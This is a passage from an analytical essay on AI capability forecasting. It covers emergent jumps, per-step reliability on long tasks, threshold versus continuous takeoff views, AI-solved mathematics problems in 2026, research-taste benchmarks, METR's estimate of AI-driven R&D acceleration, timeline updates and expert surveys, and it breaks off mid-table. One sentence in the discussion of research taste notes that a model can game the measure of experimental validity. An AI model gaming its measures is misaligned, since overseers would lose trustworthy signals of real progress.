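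Baherwani and colleagues provide stronger evidence of a real jump, because they found a cause. The probability their models gave to the right next token, a continuous measure, stayed very small and then rose sharply between one saved copy and the next. At the same moment, several attention heads began to attend to the relevant earlier tokens. When the researchers transplanted those attention patterns into the copy saved just before the jump, it gained most of the later performance. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports abrupt changes on several continuous measures at once. These results concern small models during training, whereas Schaeffer and colleagues compared finished models of different sizes, so both sets of findings can be right.

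*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) suggests sensible tests for claims of abrupt gains. A reported jump is more credible if it persists when researchers change the scoring rule, change the prompt, and analyze easy and hard questions separately, and if they can find the mechanism behind it. Few publicized jumps have passed all of these tests.

### Fifty steps in a row

An employer has little use for a report with 49 of 50 steps right if the one wrong step ruins the conclusion. For such work, the all-or-nothing score is what matters, and a jump in it is real even if the underlying ability improved smoothly. Applying the same formula to steps instead of tokens shows how large the jump can be.

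| Success on each step | Success on a 50-step task | Length of task completed half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 8% | about 14 steps |
| 99% | 61% | about 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 95% | about 693 steps |

A test of single steps would show a gain of less than five points from the top row to the bottom one, while the chance of completing the whole task rises from nearly zero to nearly 100%.

The last column also shows how a steady trend in METR's time horizons can coexist with sudden changes in what people can delegate. If longer tasks differ only in having more steps, the horizon doubles when the error rate per step halves. Suppose this happens every seven months, as in METR's original trend. A model that fails on 10% of steps almost never finishes a 50-step task. Seven months later, a new model finishes 8% of the time, and 21 months after that, another finishes 73% of the time. Within two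 years, a company that had tried only the first model would badly underestimate what it could delegate.

The formula assumes that errors are independent and never corrected, and Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that independence does not strictly hold. An agent that runs its own code can often notice a mistake and repair it. If it fails on 5% of steps but repairs four out of five failures, only 1% of steps stay wrong, and its success rate on a 50-step task rises from 8% to 61%. Checking one's work is a very general procedure, so learning it could produce a jump across many kinds of task. But a developer could get the same increase by training away hundreds of unrelated weaknesses, and the final score would not show which had happened.

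### A threshold for general reasoning

Some people expect a much larger jump than any of these. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could be catastrophic, expects a sharp change once a system becomes generally intelligent. Ruthenis defends this position in *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take on Alignment*, a LessWrong post written before OpenAI released its first reasoning models, arguing that a system either has general intelligence or lacks it.

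Ruthenis's main analogy is with computational universality. A machine either can run any program or cannot, regardless of its size. He thinks human minds passed a similar threshold. People can form a concept of something entirely new and then plan with it. For example, someone who hears the rules of an unfamiliar game can work out a few good moves before playing it.

In the discussion below the post, he explained why a network would acquire this ability late. A procedure for reasoning about anything is less efficient than special rules on simple problems. It becomes useful only once a system has a detailed picture of the world and many heuristics for the procedure to use. Training would therefore favor heuristics for a long time, and when the general procedure did form, it could draw on everything the system had learned. This is why Ruthenis can hold the bluntest version of the heuristics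 view about today's models and still expect a sudden takeoff.

One commenter objected that the threshold for running any program is very low and that ordinary computers crossed it decades ago. The commenter added that universal planning methods exist in theory but have produced far less progress than the slow accumulation of knowledge and better techniques, and that humans surpassed other animals mainly because language and culture let them accumulate useful ideas. Ruthenis answered that being able to represent any idea is different from being able to plan with it. The distinction is coherent, but neither of them could name an observation that would settle the disagreement.

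Another commenter proposed a compromise, based on the sum

1 + *r* + *r*² + *r*³ + … = 1 / (1 − *r*)

The sum is 2 when *r* is 0.5, 10 when *r* is 0.9, and infinite when *r* reaches 1. Similarly, an ability could grow steadily while its effects grew explosively near a critical point. If *r* is an agent's chance of success on each step, the formula also gives the average number of steps it takes up to and including its first error. So smooth gains in reliability can produce much of what the threshold view predicts without any binary property.

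Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who used to work at OpenAI, expects smooth gains for an economic reason. *Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) argues that a slightly worse version of a technology is easier to build than the technology itself, so somebody will build it first. A slightly worse version of AGI would already transform the world. The economy would therefore be changing very fast by the time AGI arrived, and the last step would be small.

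The two sides disagree about whether the slightly worse version is nearly as useful. If general reasoning is all or nothing, a system that narrowly falls short of it may be much less useful than one that has it. Long tasks give this view some support, since an agent that is 95% reliable per step is a poor substitute for one that is 99.9% reliable. But buyers can split up the work, check it and use the weaker agent for shorter tasks, as they do now, which favors Christiano's view.

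Progress can be continuous and still be fast. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, by Scott Alexander, compares it to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but steep. The essay describes a model by the researcher Tom Davidson in which AI takes about three years to go from being able to do 20% of jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them, and then becomes clearly superhuman within another year.

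### The record of 2025 and 2026

Broad measures such as Epoch's index and METR's time horizons have risen without an obvious break, though the growth in time horizons has sped up. This fits Christiano's expectation, but it is only weak evidence against a threshold. Averages hide jumps in single skills, and a threshold that models have not yet reached would not show up in the data.

Scores on individual tests have risen much more abruptly, as with o1-preview on the disguised block puzzles and GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3. Astra's jump at first looks like what Ruthenis described, since the test requires a model to make sense of an unfamiliar game.

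Astra's other results are evidence against the idea that it acquired a procedure for reasoning about anything. By Epoch's first figures, it is only several months of ordinary progress ahead of its predecessor. A model that had just acquired such a procedure should have improved sharply on most tests where scores were not already close to the maximum. Astra's jump on this test looks more like the result of gaining one important skill, or several that the test happens to require together.

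A commenter on Ruthenis's post predicted that a good test of reasoning about new problems would show a modest amount of this ability in language models, and that the amount would grow more or less continuously. That prediction has held up better than the view that a system either has general intelligence or lacks it. Even the rapid rise in scores on the original ARC during 2024 had intermediate steps, with o1-preview scoring well above GPT-4o and well below o3.

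Ruthenis can reply that all of these models are still below the threshold. He also thinks that a weak general reasoner would be hard to distinguish from a very large collection of heuristics. Both points may be true, but they make his view hard to test in advance, because it is consistent with almost any record of progress before models cross the threshold. A forecaster might reasonably assign some probability to a threshold without raising it each time models do well on another benchmark.

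Christiano's test is also unresolved. He calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. A four-year doubling requires growth of about 19% a year, and the world economy has been growing at around 3%. A break in the trend would not by itself show that models had learned a new general procedure, because AI systems that speed up AI research could make the trend steeper regardless of what they have learned.

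*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) is a RAND report drafted mainly by language models under human direction. It treats the speed of capability gains as a main point of disagreement among forecasters. It recommends monitoring that can detect breaks in a trend as well as project it forward, and warns that annual assessments would be too slow if transformative systems arrive in the late 2020s. If Davidson's three-year estimate is right, there would be only about three annual reviews during the move from a fifth of all jobs to all of them.

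## Original research as a test of the two views

Nearly every forecast of very rapid AI progress assumes that models will be able to do research, which is also where the two views disagree most. On the heuristics view, models should recombine known methods and seldom get far beyond published work, while on the general-procedure view, original results should become common. An open problem is in one respect a cleaner test than addition in base 9 or a disguised block puzzle, because a model cannot have memorised an answer that nobody has. But the training data may contain all the methods needed to find the answer, and most of the argument is about how much credit a model deserves for combining them.

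### Two standards set in advance

In early 2025 Wyeth wrote that language models had never done anything important, such as proving a theorem that anyone cared about or making a new connection in any science. He and the AI researcher Abram Demski then asked readers for counterexamples in *Have LLMs Generated Novel Insights?* (2025). Wyeth expected there to be none, but Demski thought there might be some, because a model can piece together facts that no single document states. In one experiment he cited, researchers trained a model on the distances between an unnamed city and several known ones, and the model worked out that the unnamed city was Paris.

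All the counterexamples readers offered were open to objection. Google DeepMind's FunSearch had found a new cap set (a collection of points with no three in a line) in eight dimensions, but the language model's only role was to write millions of candidate programs for a larger search. In a paper by Ghrist, Gould and Lopez, a model suggested a conjecture and found a neater proof than the mathematicians' own. They had proved it first, though, and they picked the model's good proof out of many bad ones. Wyeth said he was looking for "conceptual knowledge production", which is vague, but he also gave a usable test. A proof of any open conjecture would count, unless somebody had made up the conjecture for the purpose.

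In *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, TsviBT (2023) put the chance of AGI within the next 10 to 15 years at 3% to 10%. When commenters asked what would change that estimate, TsviBT eventually named three achievements: a model coming up, on its own, with many concepts that mathematicians find as interesting as those their colleagues invent; a model doing insightful science on its own; or a model matching the language models of the time with 1/300 of the training data.

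These demands are stricter than Wyeth's, and the first is hard to score. TsviBT pointed out that a short script could print thousands of new definitions, a few of them useful by luck, so a count of new concepts would mean little. But TsviBT thought being the first to propose one of the standard notions of curvature would have been "pretty crazy". TsviBT also suggested removing every mention of angular momentum from a model's training data and testing whether the model could learn to reason about it from a few examples. Nick Tarleton, a commenter, expected that reasoning models would soon manage this. TsviBT agreed that this would not be very surprising and withdrew the example as confused, because an idea like angular momentum is spread across centuries of other work. It is unclear, for instance, whether researchers should also delete the cross product, which came later but makes the idea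 easier to find.

Another commenter, Raemon, doubted that finding new concepts is a separate kind of achievement. In Raemon's view, creative people combine existing ideas, and they do it better than others because they have better building blocks and search the combinations more efficiently. If that is right, recombining known methods and finding new ones differ only in degree, and proponents of the heuristics view need to explain how far recombination can go.

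### The mathematics of 2026

AI passed Wyeth's test repeatedly in the autumn of 2026. In September, OpenAI's models solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, which concerns whether the standard equations of fluid flow can break down. By October, AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems, according to *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). The typical AI researcher in a December 2024 survey had expected a result of this kind in about 2054.

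Three more results came from OpenAI on 24 November. One of them settles how fast it is possible to multiply two large square tables of numbers, called matrices. The method people learn at school takes about *n*³ operations for tables with *n* rows. Over several decades, researchers had brought the exponent down from 3 to about 2.37, and many expected the true value to be 2. Andreas Maier (2026) describes the answer in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. For *n* = 10,000, and ignoring constant factors, the school method takes a trillion operations and the best possible method takes

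10,000^(9/4) = 10⁹

or one billion.

The other two results concern linear programming, the problem of finding the best plan under a list of limits, such as the cheapest delivery schedule for a fixed number of trucks. They address what Sophie Huiberts (2026), in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, calls the two big open problems in optimisation. The first result is a strongly polynomial algorithm, an efficient one whose number of steps does not depend on how many digits the numbers have. The second disproves the polynomial Hirsch conjecture. The possible plans form a many-dimensional solid with flat faces, and under the conjecture a fairly short path along the edges would join any two corners.

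### New ideas, old techniques or search

Two of these results are theorems whose form narrows down how a machine could have found them. A program might find a faster way to multiply matrices by trial and error, generating many methods and keeping the best. But OpenAI's proof also rules out every method with an exponent below 9/4, including methods nobody has thought of, and searching through methods could not establish that. Nobody had previously proved that the exponent was above 2.

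The Hirsch result is similar. The conjecture allowed the longest path to grow as any fixed power of the problem's size, so no single solid could refute it. A disproof needs an infinite family of solids whose paths outgrow every such power, and an argument that covers the whole family. The disproof also shows that the new algorithm for linear programming cannot simply walk along edges from whichever corner it is given, as the classic simplex method does.

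So the systems did more than test cases until one worked, but this doesn't show that the ideas in their proofs are new. A long argument can combine known techniques in an order nobody had tried, which is roughly what Ruthenis means when he calls the mathematics conceptually stale. A prover with fairly narrow skills can also prove a theorem that covers infinitely many cases.

The Navier–Stokes result came from large numbers of agents working in parallel, so search is a natural explanation. A commenter on Demski's question had already observed that mathematicians search too, thinking up five half-baked generalisations, rejecting four, finding that the fifth also fails, and noticing a useful trick along the way. The comparison is fair, but an AI company can make far more attempts than a mathematician can.

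Blind search would not find a proof, however many attempts the company paid for. As an invented example, suppose a proof requires 100 choices with ten plausible options each. Picking at random gets them all right once in 10^100 attempts, while a system that picks correctly 95% of the time gets them all right about once in 170. A proof checker can help by confirming that each intermediate claim is true, but it cannot confirm that a true claim helps complete the proof. The models must therefore be very good at recognizing promising steps. This ability might consist of thousands of heuristics, in mathematicians as well as in models.

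### What a checker adds

A defender of the heuristics view can accept all this and reply that mathematics is a special case. Software can check a proof, and it can't check most research. The difference is large enough to calculate. Suppose a model's proposed solution is right once in 10,000 attempts, and its developers pay for 50,000 attempts. The chance that at least one is right is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^50,000 ≈ 99.3%

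With a perfect checker, the developers also know which one. Now suppose the same model's answers are checked only by a human reviewer, who accepts every right answer but also 1% of the wrong ones. The reviewer will accept about five right answers and 500 wrong ones, so an accepted answer has only a 1% chance of being right.

This reply would be more persuasive if its supporters had made it earlier. Ruthenis doubted in 2025 that even mathematics was checkable enough, and Todd, who was more optimistic about AI than most, had expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new insights. A forecaster who at the start of 2026 gave such a run of proofs a 30% chance if models learn general procedures and a 5% chance if they learn heuristics should now multiply the odds by six, which moves even odds to 86:14. If the forecaster already thought that heuristics with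 a checker and enough computing power had a 15% chance, the factor is only two, and even odds move to 67:33. (All of these percentages are invented.)

Checkability also does not fully predict where discovery has sped up. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026) compiles public data on the rate of discoveries. The rate had risen sharply for security flaws in software and somewhat for mathematics, but not dramatically for optimisations, such as faster algorithms. A program can usually confirm that an optimisation works, so checkability alone would predict a larger rise there. Secrecy is one possible explanation, since companies have good reason to keep faster algorithms to themselves. The data also predates that autumn's proofs.

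On 11 September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, published a different objection in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. Terence Tao and the other signatories accept that AI can now solve major problems. They argue that companies harm mathematics by treating famous problems as a benchmark, because solving them is only a proxy for understanding. People have valued hard problems partly for the theories mathematicians had to build to solve them, and a machine might solve one without producing much that anyone can reuse.

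The medallists' objection is close to TsviBT's first demand, and counting solved problems doesn't resolve it. The objection matters less for forecasts of AI research than for mathematics, because a laboratory can use a better training method without understanding why it works. Much of machine learning has advanced this way. Understanding becomes important when the laboratory has to decide what to try next without a score to guide it.

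### Choosing experiments

That skill, choosing which experiments to run and what to conclude from them, is usually called research taste. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured it in *TasteVal*, using eight open-ended AI research tasks. The person or model being tested designed the experiments and interpreted the results, but the same coding agent always ran the experiments, so programming skill could not affect the comparison. They compared how efficiently each person or model used the computing power spent on experiments.

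Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best attempt on each task by any of 24 recruited experts, so it would need about 43% as much computing power to get equally far. Models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025, roughly a tenfold rise in ten months. If the trend held throughout, the best model in December 2025 was about a quarter as efficient as the experts' best attempts.

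This is strong evidence against Ruthenis's 2025 view that models left to themselves choose good ideas no more often than chance. Comparison with the best human attempt on each task is also a demanding test. But Jaffe and Sherburn supplied the tasks and a way to measure progress on them. In most research projects, someone must first decide which question is worth the computing power, and experts may need months in a field before their taste is at its best.

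METR tested something closer to that first decision. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues added longer and more open-ended tasks to METR's collection. One task, described in Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), required models to design new evaluations of AI. METR's researchers judged the designs and found none of them useful. On another task, scoring philosophical arguments, models did worse than people. How bad the first result is depends on how often METR's staff find a human colleague's proposal useful, which may not be very often, but the result is still far from beating the best of 24 experts.

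The two findings are compatible if parts of taste improve at different rates. A model can practise choosing experiments whenever the result is a number, because reinforcement learning can reward the choices that raised it. It gets much less practice at judging whether the number was worth raising.

### Everyday research work

OpenAI has measured how well its own agents do ordinary research tasks. In October 2026, the agents completed an estimated 46% of the tasks researchers gave them that would have taken a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success varied so much by type of work that OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) calls the pattern a "jagged frontier". Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the agents succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring a training run but failed at 75% of those that involved writing inference code,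 the software that runs a finished model for its users.

The argument from checkability would predict a higher score, since inference code is easier to test than most research. The heuristics view could explain the low score by the training data, which probably includes little inference code because such code is specialised and companies keep most of it private. The work may also just be harder, since tasks that take an expert two to four hours can differ widely in difficulty.

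These averages are hard to compare across months because researchers choose which tasks to give the agents. The agents improved by more than the doubling suggests if researchers gave them harder tasks in October than in March, and by less if researchers had learned to avoid the tasks that agents fail.

An agent that succeeds at 46% of such tasks would finish ten in a row about once in 2,400 tries, if failures are independent and nobody corrects them. A researcher who checks each result and redoes the failures can still save a great deal of time. Some OpenAI researchers use as much as $23,000 worth of agents' work in a day, and the company still describes humans as central to AI development. These facts are consistent with agents being very useful assistants that cannot yet run a project.

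### METR's estimate of a doubling

Faster progress at an AI company would be more direct evidence that its models help with research. From August to October 2026, a small METR team worked inside Anthropic for eleven weeks to find out whether AI was speeding up the company's work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

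Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the calculation, which uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores had risen at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from every developer lowered the estimate to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or its models might be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'.

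METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, although other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

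A doubling can be a reason to expect automated research sooner without being evidence for either view, because agents could speed up a laboratory considerably with skills its developers had trained one at a time.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, doubts that AI accounts for most of the speedup. METR's finding about training compute leaves out the compute researchers use for experiments, and a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more of it. In a model by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, doubling experimental compute relative to its usual trend speeds up overall progress by a factor of 1.24. If the factors multiply, that would leave a factor of 1.9 / 1.24, or about 1.5, for everything else.

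Tadepalli also distrusts employees' own estimates of how much AI speeds them up. In informal emoji polls on Slack, Anthropic employees said that AI made them up to 12 times as fast. Tadepalli calculates that even a sevenfold gain would imply that the company should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best models. OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep the newest models instead of going back to GPT-5.2. The median answer was 40% of the team's headcount, or 30% of its computing power, which Tadepalli calculates implies a gain of only about 1.3 times. That figure excludes any help GPT-5.2 already gave, so it probably understates AI's total contribution. Still, asking people what they would trade away seems a better guide than the Slack polls.

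### From a doubling to a date

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, used METR's estimate to revise its forecasts. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) had shortened the group's timelines only slightly. Three months later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. By their definition, this milestone is reached when a company would rather rely only on AI researchers than on a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

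Their first step was to isolate AI's share of the acceleration. They put it at 1.7, and a simple calculation gives about the same figure. If progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, then

1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72

This surprised them because, in August, even their most aggressive model had implied less than a 4% chance of a figure of 1.7 or more by November.

They then forecast the date in several ways.

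| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in models' research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in AI's help to researchers per point on Epoch's index | July or December 2027 |
| Run the full model and keep only the runs that match a factor of 1.7 in November 2026 | February 2027 |

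The agreement between these dates is weaker evidence than it seems, because several of the methods depend on reports from the same company. The last method is also sensitive to error, because it keeps only runs that were very unlikely under the model and treats METR's estimate of 1.7 as exact. If that estimate is too high, as Tadepalli's argument suggests, the method selects the wrong runs. When Lifland and colleagues also required the runs to match a factor of 1.2 in May, the date moved later, since growth from 1.2 to 1.7 is slower than in most of the selected runs.

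In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) thought the update was in the right direction but put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He said many people were now making updates they should have made months earlier.

### What the extrapolation assumes about taste

In the AI Futures model, a laboratory's progress depends on how many experiments it can run and how much it learns from each. Coding agents let it run more experiments, but computing power limits the number. Research taste determines how much the laboratory learns from each experiment, so once agents do most of the coding, further acceleration depends heavily on taste.

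The forecasting model measures research taste in standard deviations among human researchers. In a published version, a researcher 3.1 standard deviations above the median, or about one in a thousand, gets 3.7 times as much out of each experiment as the median researcher. AI models gain about 3 standard deviations for each year of progress at the 2025 pace. At twice that pace they gain about 6 a year, so an AI model that starts at the human median reaches the one-in-a-thousand level in about six months. The 2027 dates come largely from this calculation.

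It works only if all of taste improves at that rate, including the parts that nobody can score. ronbodkin (2026), in *AI Takeoff*, tests this assumption by splitting taste into "transfer" and "validity". Transfer is the share of an improvement in a small experiment that survives in a full-size model. A laboratory learns this share each time it trains a full-size model, so AI can learn from the result. Validity is how well the measured improvement corresponds to what the laboratory wants, such as a model that is better at real work. Feedback on validity is slow, and a model can game the measure.

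If both improve by 3 standard deviations for each year of progress at the 2025 pace, this version predicts AI that beats top experts at virtually everything in June 2027, a month before the AI Futures Project's own median. If validity improves by only 0.5 standard deviations, the date moves to February 2029. In the AI Futures model's terms, an improvement of 3 standard deviations multiplies the value of an experiment by about 3.6, while an improvement of 0.5 raises it by less than a quarter.

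Both rates for validity are guesses, and there is little evidence about the true rate. *TasteVal* mostly measured skill at experiments with a score, and its results give good reason to expect fast growth in that skill. METR's test of evaluation design comes closer to measuring validity, and models did very badly on it, but one result is not enough to estimate a growth rate. If the general-procedure view is right, the rate is more likely to be near 3, because judgment learned on measurable problems should carry over to other problems. If the heuristics view is right, validity would improve only as fast as developers could collect examples of good judgment and reward it.

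In ronbodkin's model, a sixfold difference in that rate delays the date by 20 months, because faster progress on everything measurable partly makes up for slow growth in validity. Tadepalli points to a step where the delay could be much longer, the step from automating AI research to mastering other fields. Many people with long timelines accept that AI may soon automate AI research but dispute that such a system would quickly master everything else, because other fields need data that can only come from work in those fields. METR studied progress inside one AI company, and its findings there are not evidence of how fast an automated AI researcher could learn to run a clinical trial.

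## What experts forecast and how the forecasts have fared

The AI Futures Project and Tadepalli both explain how they get from evidence to a date. Most experts never publish such reasoning, so surveys are the main source on what they expect. But survey researchers usually ask for dates and seldom ask experts to explain them, so it is hard to tell how much of the disagreement comes from different beliefs about what models learn.

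### What the surveys found

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, or AAAI (2025), surveyed 475 researchers for a report on the future of the field. The research group AI Impacts runs a series of larger surveys of people who have published at leading AI venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the autumn 2023 survey. Todd reports a result from the next survey, which AI Impacts ran in December 2024 and published in September 2026.

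The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly puts new questions to experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments). The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the panel's most recent forecasts of general capability.

| Survey | Date and respondents | Event | Result |
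|---|---|---|---|
| AAAI | Published March 2025; 475 researchers | Scaling up current approaches yields AGI | 76% think it unlikely |
| AI Impacts | Autumn 2023; 2,778 researchers | Unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 50% chance by 2047 |
| AI Impacts | Autumn 2023; part of the same sample | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than people | 50% chance by 2116 |
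| AI Impacts | December 2024; over 1,000 researchers | AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | Median of about 2054 |
| LEAP | April–May 2026; experts on the panel | Most panelists agree that AGI exists | 80% chance before 2100; if it happens, median of 2050 |

AAAI came closest to asking about the two views. Gizmodo's *AI Experts Say We’re on the Wrong Path to Achieving Human-Like AI* overstates the answer in saying that the field is pursuing AGI the wrong way. A researcher could agree with the 76% and still expect AGI within ten years, as Ruthenis did, because one more idea might be enough. "Current approaches" is also vague, since in early 2025 it could have meant larger pretraining runs alone or those runs plus reinforcement learning and agent harnesses.

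LEAP's 2050 is easy to misread, because it applies only if AGI arrives this century. The median expert gives that an 80% chance, so the overall chance by 2050 is roughly 0.8 × 50% = 40%, and even odds come in the late 2050s. (This multiplies one median by another, so it is only approximate.)

The 2054 estimate for mathematics is close to the corresponding estimate in the 2023 survey, which was 27 years away, or about 2050. AI Impacts and Todd may have calculated the two figures differently, but there is no sign that the first reasoning models, which came out between the surveys, had brought the date closer. OpenAI's models solved the Navier–Stokes problem 21 months after the second survey.

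Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) is a long-running assessment of AI's development (Smith 2026, *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*). Its latest report, issued in November 2026, finds that scaling is hitting limits and that AI "is not yet paying its way", according to Constantin (2026) in *Stanford AI100 report*. The claim about scaling is hard to score without a date or a measure. If it refers to larger pretraining runs, it could be true even while models keep improving quickly by other means, as they did that autumn.

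### How much depends on the wording

Some of the spread in these dates comes from how the questions were asked. AI Impacts asked half its respondents for the years by which an event would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of happening, and the other half for the chance that it would happen within a given number of years. For machines that can do every task, the first group gave a 50% chance within 17 years, and the second group gave a 50% chance within 34. Nobody knows which way of asking gives more accurate answers, so Grace and colleagues weighted the two equally.

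The gap between the forecasts for tasks and occupations is even larger, at 69 years. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Grace and colleagues call the gap surprising and can't fully account for it. The question about all occupations came after questions about truck drivers, surgeons and shop assistants, which may have made respondents think about physical work. Some may also have estimated when employers would adopt the machines, although the instructions were to consider only feasibility.

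Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reanalysed the 2023 data and combined the two questions. The combined forecast gives a 20% chance of full automation by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. He also found that other people had quoted the task forecast, which gives 2047, far more often than the occupation forecast, which gives a later date for nearly the same question.

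The surveys' definitions also differ. LEAP's AGI has to outperform 90% of professionals at most of the useful work in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. That is easier to meet than the definition behind the 2047 forecast, which requires doing every task, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people. LEAP's respondents also answered two and a half years later, after a great deal of progress. Both differences should have made LEAP's date earlier than 2047, but it was later. The choice of respondents and the method of combining their answers can evidently matter more than a large difference in the question.

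Wording can't explain why people disagree when they answer the same question, though. In Adamczewski's tables for 2023, 15% of respondents put the chance that machines could do every task within 20 years at 4% or less, and another 15% put it at 75% or more. In their RAND report, Sarma and colleagues attribute much of the apparent disagreement to definitions, but observe that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

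### What the experts disagree about

Sarma and colleagues call the question of whether scaling is enough "arguably the central disagreement in AGI forecasting". They also discuss disagreements about how fast the economy would absorb capable systems and how fast capability would grow. The ranking is a judgment about the literature and isn't based on a survey. Language models drafted most of the report, so the ranking may mostly reflect how often this argument appears in print, which is a poor measure of how much of the spread in forecasts it explains.

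The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) held interviews and a workshop to find out what AI systems still lacked in September 2025. Its list includes insufficient adaptability and little capacity for original insight, which the heuristics view predicts, and poor reliability, which fits either view. The institute attributes much of the earlier progress on these weaknesses to more computing power and leaves open how much of the remaining progress will need new research ideas.

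Only LEAP has asked a large panel something like the question about generalisation and published the panel's reasons. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) surveyed 277 experts in August and September 2025. They predicted what share of the panel's experts would agree, by the end of 2030, that each of seven weaknesses was a serious limitation of the best AI systems. For a limited ability to generalise, the median prediction was 50%, and the middle half of predictions ran from 25% to 60%. Only metacognition, which includes knowing what one does not know and continuing to learn, had a higher median, at 55%. The median was 30% for shallow reasoning and 20% for memory.

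These are predictions of a vote, so an expert who is certain that models will generalise well by 2030, but expects half of the panel to disagree, should answer 50%. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* describes how the institute misreported the results of a similar question. It had said that experts gave a 23% chance to a scenario of rapid progress, when the average expert had predicted that 23% of panelists would choose that scenario as the closest match to reality. The institute later corrected the wording.

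The experts' written reasons are more useful than their percentages, and the disagreement in them is very close to the dispute between the two views. Experts who expected few colleagues to see generalisation as a serious problem pointed to transfer between tasks, synthetic data and models that learn while they work. Those who expected many to see it that way tended to think that the weakness was inherent in the architecture and that models would still fail on tasks unlike their training data.

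The panel was divided in the same way over mathematics. LEAP asked how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem. The median expert gave 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Most of those with high forecasts thought that gradual improvements to language models would be enough, especially with proof checkers and human collaborators. Those with low forecasts often argued that a system built on pattern matching could not produce the deep new concepts such a problem needs. One of them, an expert in the field, accepted that models could get new results by applying known techniques, but only results that top mathematicians would find very easy.

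Beliefs about generalisation are among the reasons experts give for their forecasts, but nobody has measured how much of the spread they cause. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) attributes about half of the variation in forecasts to disagreement between experts and about half to the uncertainty each expert expresses. Even if views of what models learn explained all the disagreement, the half due to uncertainty would remain. Some of that uncertainty could also be about what models learn, since an expert who can't decide between the two views will give a wide range.

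As groups, computer scientists, economists, people in the AI industry and policy researchers gave much the same forecasts in the panel's first three waves. Only 32 of 408 comparisons between the groups showed a statistically significant difference, not many more than chance would produce. Computer scientists presumably know more about circuits and training than economists do, but that knowledge has not led them to a distinct forecast.

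People who expect the same benchmark scores can also disagree about when AGI will arrive. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the example of Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize who has argued for timelines of several decades. They disagree about how much progress toward AGI a benchmark score represents. Part of this may be a disagreement about generalisation, but a long timeline can equally rest on slow adoption or the messiness of real jobs.

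LEAP's spring 2026 wave included a question about which factors would enable or block AGI by 2040. The answers should help to separate these reasons, but the institute's summary of the wave mentions the question without reporting any answers.

### Forecasts against outcomes

Some of the forecasts can now be checked because their deadlines have passed. Todd's review from October 2026 covers about 18 months of forecasts, including those he made as a member of LEAP. Epoch AI scored a survey in which 421 people, many of them early in AI careers, forecast developments in 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers forecasts that 169 experts and superforecasters made in 2022.

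| Question | Who forecast it | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
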